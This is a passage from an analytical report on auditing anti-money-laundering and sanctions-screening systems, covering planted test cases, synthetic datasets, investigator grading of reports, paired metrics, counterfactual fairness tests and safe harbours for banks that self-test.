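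The FCA began testing firms' filters with artificial data in 2022, according to UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology will impact*. When names matched the British sanctions list exactly, 90 per cent of the alerts identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75 per cent when the spellings were slightly altered. If these are shares of the alerts raised, as the FCA's wording suggests, they exclude names that raised no alert and may understate how many the filters missed.

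The explanations for the failures are more informative than the averages. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default. Names that exceeded a character limit failed without raising an alert. Titles such as honorifics lowered some match scores below the alert threshold. In several cases, the firm had to ask its software supplier why a category of names had failed. Whole groups of names could go unscreened without anyone at those firms gaming a metric.

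Testing for laundering is harder because the auditor has to plant a history of transactions, not just a name. The test should also include innocent lookalikes. For each fictional restaurant that splits criminal cash into deposits below $10,000, the auditor could create another whose similar deposits come from a legitimate catering contract. The cases should go through the whole process, from software to reviewer, and the auditor should withdraw them before a report reaches the financial intelligence unit.

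An auditor might test the system with 100 guilty restaurants and 100 innocent ones. If the software flags 70 of the guilty restaurants, reviewers escalate 50 and the bank decides to report 45, the auditor can see that 30 cases were lost at the threshold, 20 in the first review and five at the final decision. If the bank also decides to report 40 of the innocent restaurants, its decisions hardly depend on guilt. That would be fairly direct evidence of over-reporting, which a test with only guilty cases would miss.

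The same pairs can also be used to test language-model agents, which can process thousands of them cheaply. In tests by Torres and colleagues, even the system whose citations were nearly all real scored only 0.76 out of 1 for changing its decision and reasons coherently when the facts changed.

Banks will learn to pass any test they can study. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial dataset that the FCA built with outside partners for companies developing detection software. The FCA and its partners took anonymised bank data, added laundering patterns such as structuring and circular payments, varied them, and generated a new dataset from the result. Standard detection methods found some patterns easily and others with difficulty, as the designers intended. Only selected firms could use the data, during a development exercise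 that the FCA ran from 13 May to 8 July 2026.

Gosland and colleagues warn that firms may get better at finding the patterns planted in the artificial data without getting better at finding crime. Firms could also mistake quirks of that data for signs of laundering. The method for producing the data generates each transaction independently, so it does not reproduce well behaviour that depends on the order of events. The dataset also contains only laundering methods that experts already know.

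A supervisor can reduce the first problem by keeping a separate evaluation set that firms never see. The firm submits its system, or runs it under supervision, and receives only a total score. The supervisor must also limit the number of attempts. Suppose a hidden set contains 100 laundering cases and a bank submits 50 versions of a model, each of which would catch 60 per cent of such cases in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will catch about 71 cases, and the 11 above the average will be due to luck. The supervisor should therefore test the chosen version once more on fresh cases, and regularly replace the cases in the hidden set.

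### Feedback from investigators

The financial intelligence unit could measure how useful a bank's reports are to the police, which planted cases cannot do, by drawing 200 of them at random each year and asking investigators to grade them. The grades might distinguish reports that gave the police new and relevant information, reports that repeated what they already knew, and reports that gave no reason for suspicion. Random selection matters because a bank learns nothing about its useless reports if investigators comment only on their successes.

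Italy's unit already rates every report, as the study by Gara and colleagues showed. Norwegian insurance investigators get no systematic feedback from the authorities, according to Goldar and colleagues. Some reports become useful only years later, so the unit should grade the same sample again after, say, three years. Until then, a low grade is evidence that the report lacked substance, but the report may still prove useful.

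### Paired measures and a log of changes

A bank can make any single measure look better by letting another cost rise. Pairing each measure with a check on that cost makes this harder:

| Apparent improvement | Counts as progress only if |
|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | Estimated misses do not rise |
| Higher conversion rate | Investigators rate the reports at least as highly |
| Faster reviews | Staff recognise as many planted cases |
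| Fewer high-risk customers | An independent reader agrees with the closures and new ratings |

The FCA gives an example of why faster reviews need a check. Analysts at a wholesale bank, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped a mandatory step when reviewing sanctions alerts and missed a connection to the sanctioned owner of some ships. The bank then processed salary payments for people working on the ships.

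The pairing fails if the sample is too small. Suppose an auditor finds four missed cases in 1,000 before a change and eight in another 1,000 after it. The miss rate may have doubled, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance. A manager could truthfully report "no significant increase", and a smaller sample would make that result more likely. The bank should instead set the largest acceptable increase in advance and show that the true increase is probably below it.

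Sampling the alerts that the change would remove is more efficient. If a new threshold would remove 6,000 alerts, staff can review 300 of them first. If nine deserve a report, the change would lose about 180 reports, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 80 to 340. Under the paired rule, the bank should not make the change. The case against it is weaker under the loss function. With the weights used earlier, the change would cost society about $100,000 more than it saves, but the interval is wide enough that it might be worthwhile. The paired rule is still a sensible default, because managers see the savings at once and may never see the missed reports.

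A log of changes shows who made each choice and what that person knew at the time. Each entry should give the old and new thresholds, who proposed and approved the change, the sample results, the number of available staff, and a prediction of how alerts and misses will change, which an auditor can later compare with the outcome. For machine-learning systems and agents, the log should also cover new training labels, model versions and instructions, since any of these can change the effective threshold even when the configured threshold stays the same.

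In 2015 New York's financial regulator (NYDFS) proposed a more drastic rule, which would have forbidden firms from changing their monitoring to reduce suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the staff to review alerts. The comparison of drafts in NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows that the final version dropped the ban. Firms must instead ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited", and must document any part of the system that needs material improvement.

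WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) explains that the ban would have stopped firms from adjusting their systems when they produced large numbers of false positives. That was a good reason to drop it, since reducing alerts can be sensible tuning. But the final rule does not require a firm to show that it isn't missing more suspicious activity, so a bad change could comply if it were well documented. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year, which at least makes it harder for executives to deny responsibility. The rule does not cover federally chartered banks, so it would not have applied to U.S. Bank.

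### Testing for unequal treatment

A model can have a low total loss even if most of its mistakes affect one group. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, from July 2026, describes how to test whether a model's output depends on customers' behaviour or directly on a protected characteristic such as their country.

Suppose a model flags 4 per cent of foreign customers. The tester estimates how those customers would have behaved had they been domestic and feeds that behaviour into the model, but leaves them marked as foreign. The model then flags 3 per cent. When the tester also marks them as domestic, the model flags 2 per cent.

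Total effect = 4% − 2% = 2 percentage points

Indirect effect, through behaviour = 4% − 3% = 1 point

Direct effect of country = 3% − 2% = 1 point

The study treats a sizeable direct effect as unfair but the indirect effect as potentially acceptable, because behaviour can be a legitimate sign of risk. It also calculates a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the tester changes the country. The flip rate is a quick first check, but it does not show whether the new decision helps or harms the customer.

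The researchers tested three models on about five million simulated transactions. The data did not include customers' countries, so the researchers inferred them from bank names and the currencies used. They measured behaviour by combining the number and value of each account's transactions. The table shows accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of laundering found (1 is perfect). It gives the direct effects for 21 countries as a percentage of the model's flagging rate when the country is set to the United States.

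| Model | F1 without country and behaviour | F1 with them | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.15 | 0.19 | −1% | −53% to +43% |
| Simpler network model | 0.20 | 0.42 | −14% | −79% to +590% |
| Stronger network model | 0.56 | 0.58 | +9% | −14% to +46% |

The simpler network model gained most from the extra information and also depended most directly on country. The most accurate model had much smaller direct effects, so a bank may be able to improve both accuracy and fairness by choosing a better model, although the study presents the simpler network's result as a trade-off between the two. With the decision trees, the median country had a total effect of +49 per cent, nearly all of it through behaviour, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have misunderstood how that model worked.

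The flip rates were between 0.14 and 0.21 per cent. A rate of 0.15 per cent is large for the decision-tree model, which flags only about 0.2 per cent of transactions.

The data were simulated, so the results are not evidence about real countries. The +590 per cent figure was for transactions labelled as Saudi Arabian, which happened to include laundering at more than four times the American rate in the simulation. The model had therefore found a real pattern in its data. Whether a bank may act on such a pattern is a legal and moral question that cannot be settled by this test.

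The test also depends on which inputs the auditor accepts as legitimate behaviour. If the auditor accepts a customer's earlier alerts, past discrimination in those alerts will appear as an acceptable indirect effect. Removing personal details from the model does not solve the problem. In the insurance study, products, claims and payments accounted for 85 per cent of the best model's improvement in training, but Goldar and colleagues note that these may indirectly reflect customers' demographics and finances.

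Staff decide which accounts to close after the model has run, so closures can be unfair even when the scores are fair. Auditors should therefore compare account closures by group. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers in each of two groups and closes 50 accounts in the first and 200 in the second. A reviewer reads the files with names and nationalities removed, and agrees with 40 of the closures in the first group and 80 in the second. That leaves 10 unjustified closures in the first group and 120 in the second. The second group's closure rate is four times as high as the first's, but its rate of unjustified closures is 12 times as high.

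The reviewer should also read files on accounts the bank kept, since it may have tolerated behaviour from one group that led it to close another group's accounts. Refused applicants have no account files, so a supervisor could test for unequal refusals by sending pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's name or birthplace. Many banks do not record ethnicity or religion, but a national statistics office could match bank records to its own data under its confidentiality rules and return only group totals.

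### Objections and safe harbours

A bank has a good reason not to look for its own misses, because finding them may create liability. Suppose a bank has a serious flaw that an examiner has a 10 per cent chance of finding, and the fine would be $20 million. If the bank does nothing, its expected fine is $2 million. If it finds the flaw and reports it, the fine is $5 million even after a discount of three-quarters, so a bank that cares only about money will not look.

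A safe harbour would protect a bank from penalties for misses that its own tests reveal. In the example, the fine for a self-reported flaw would have to be below $2 million to make self-testing worthwhile. If examiners used planted cases and found half of such flaws, the expected fine for doing nothing would rise to $10 million, and the discounted fine of $5 million would be low enough. Better outside tests therefore reduce the leniency a supervisor has to offer.

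The protection needs conditions, because otherwise banks could gain immunity by admitting trivial faults. The bank should draw its sample by a method agreed in advance with the supervisor, report every suspicious customer it finds, disclose the estimate and fix the cause by a deadline. The protection should not cover misses the bank already knew about or results it hid. U.S. Bank would have lost the protection when it stopped its tests and concealed the caps.

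American banks do not yet have this protection. FinCEN's assurance about responsible experiments with new technology is related but narrower. A no-action letter, in which an agency says it does not intend to act against conduct a firm has described, could cover a planned test. FinCEN was still developing a process for such letters in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FinCEN* (2026). The FCA says it is working with the firms whose screening tests revealed weaknesses to make sure they fix them. That is a more cooperative response than a fine, but it is not a promise of immunity.

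Secrecy rules are an obstacle to feedback, since disclosing an American report without authorisation can bring civil and criminal penalties. They still allow a financial intelligence unit to tell a bank, for instance, that investigators found 60 per cent of its reports on shell companies useful but only 10 per cent of those on cash deposits. For small banks, the unit could combine several years or several banks so that no grade can be traced to a single case. The planned American pilot on sharing reports with foreign branches and affiliates would help large groups connect their own suspicions, but not learn how the police assessed them.

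None of these audits measures crime directly. Random samples estimate how many customers a reviewer would report, planted cases cover only known methods, and investigators grade only the alerts they receive. A launderer whose account looks ordinary to every reviewer will escape all three. The estimates are therefore more reliable for comparing two systems than for stating how much laundering a bank misses. Even that comparison can be wrong if one system is better at finding crimes that reviewers do not recognise.

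Banks will also try to game the audits. Supervisors can publish the method while keeping the cases secret and choosing the dates and samples at random. In the FCA's sanctions tests, firms' performance improved during the programme. The firms may have repaired their filters or learned what the tests contained. Testing them on a new set of names in a different style could distinguish the two explanations.

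Independent testers help only if the bank cannot choose a lenient one. The HKMA found that a few banks had brought in outside experts, and it recommends testing by teams that neither built nor use the model. But an outside firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The supervisor could assign the tester, or at least choose the sample and keep the answer key for the planted cases.

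### What authorities have tried

Authorities and banks have tried most of these measures separately, some of them only for sanctions or in simulations.

| Measure | Most advanced use |
|---|---|
| Map of unmonitored activity | Several banks in HKMA's review regularly assess what their systems cover |
| Below-threshold testing | Banks in the same review use it to adjust thresholds, not to estimate all misses |
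| Planted cases | The FCA uses them to test sanctions screening |
| Restricted test data | The FCA ran a development exercise with artificial bank data in 2026 |
| Grades for reports | Italy's financial intelligence unit rates every report |
| Controls on threshold changes | New York has required them since 2017 |
| Counterfactual fairness tests | Researchers have applied them to simulated transactions |
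| Safe harbour for self-testing | Still a proposal |

A trial of random sampling would not be expensive. If ten banks each reviewed 1,000 customers with no alerts, at two hours per customer, the reviews would take 20,000 hours in total, as many as the invented bank with the moderate policy spends on reviews in a year. The supervisor could draw the samples, mix in planted cases and promise not to fine the banks for what the reviewers found.
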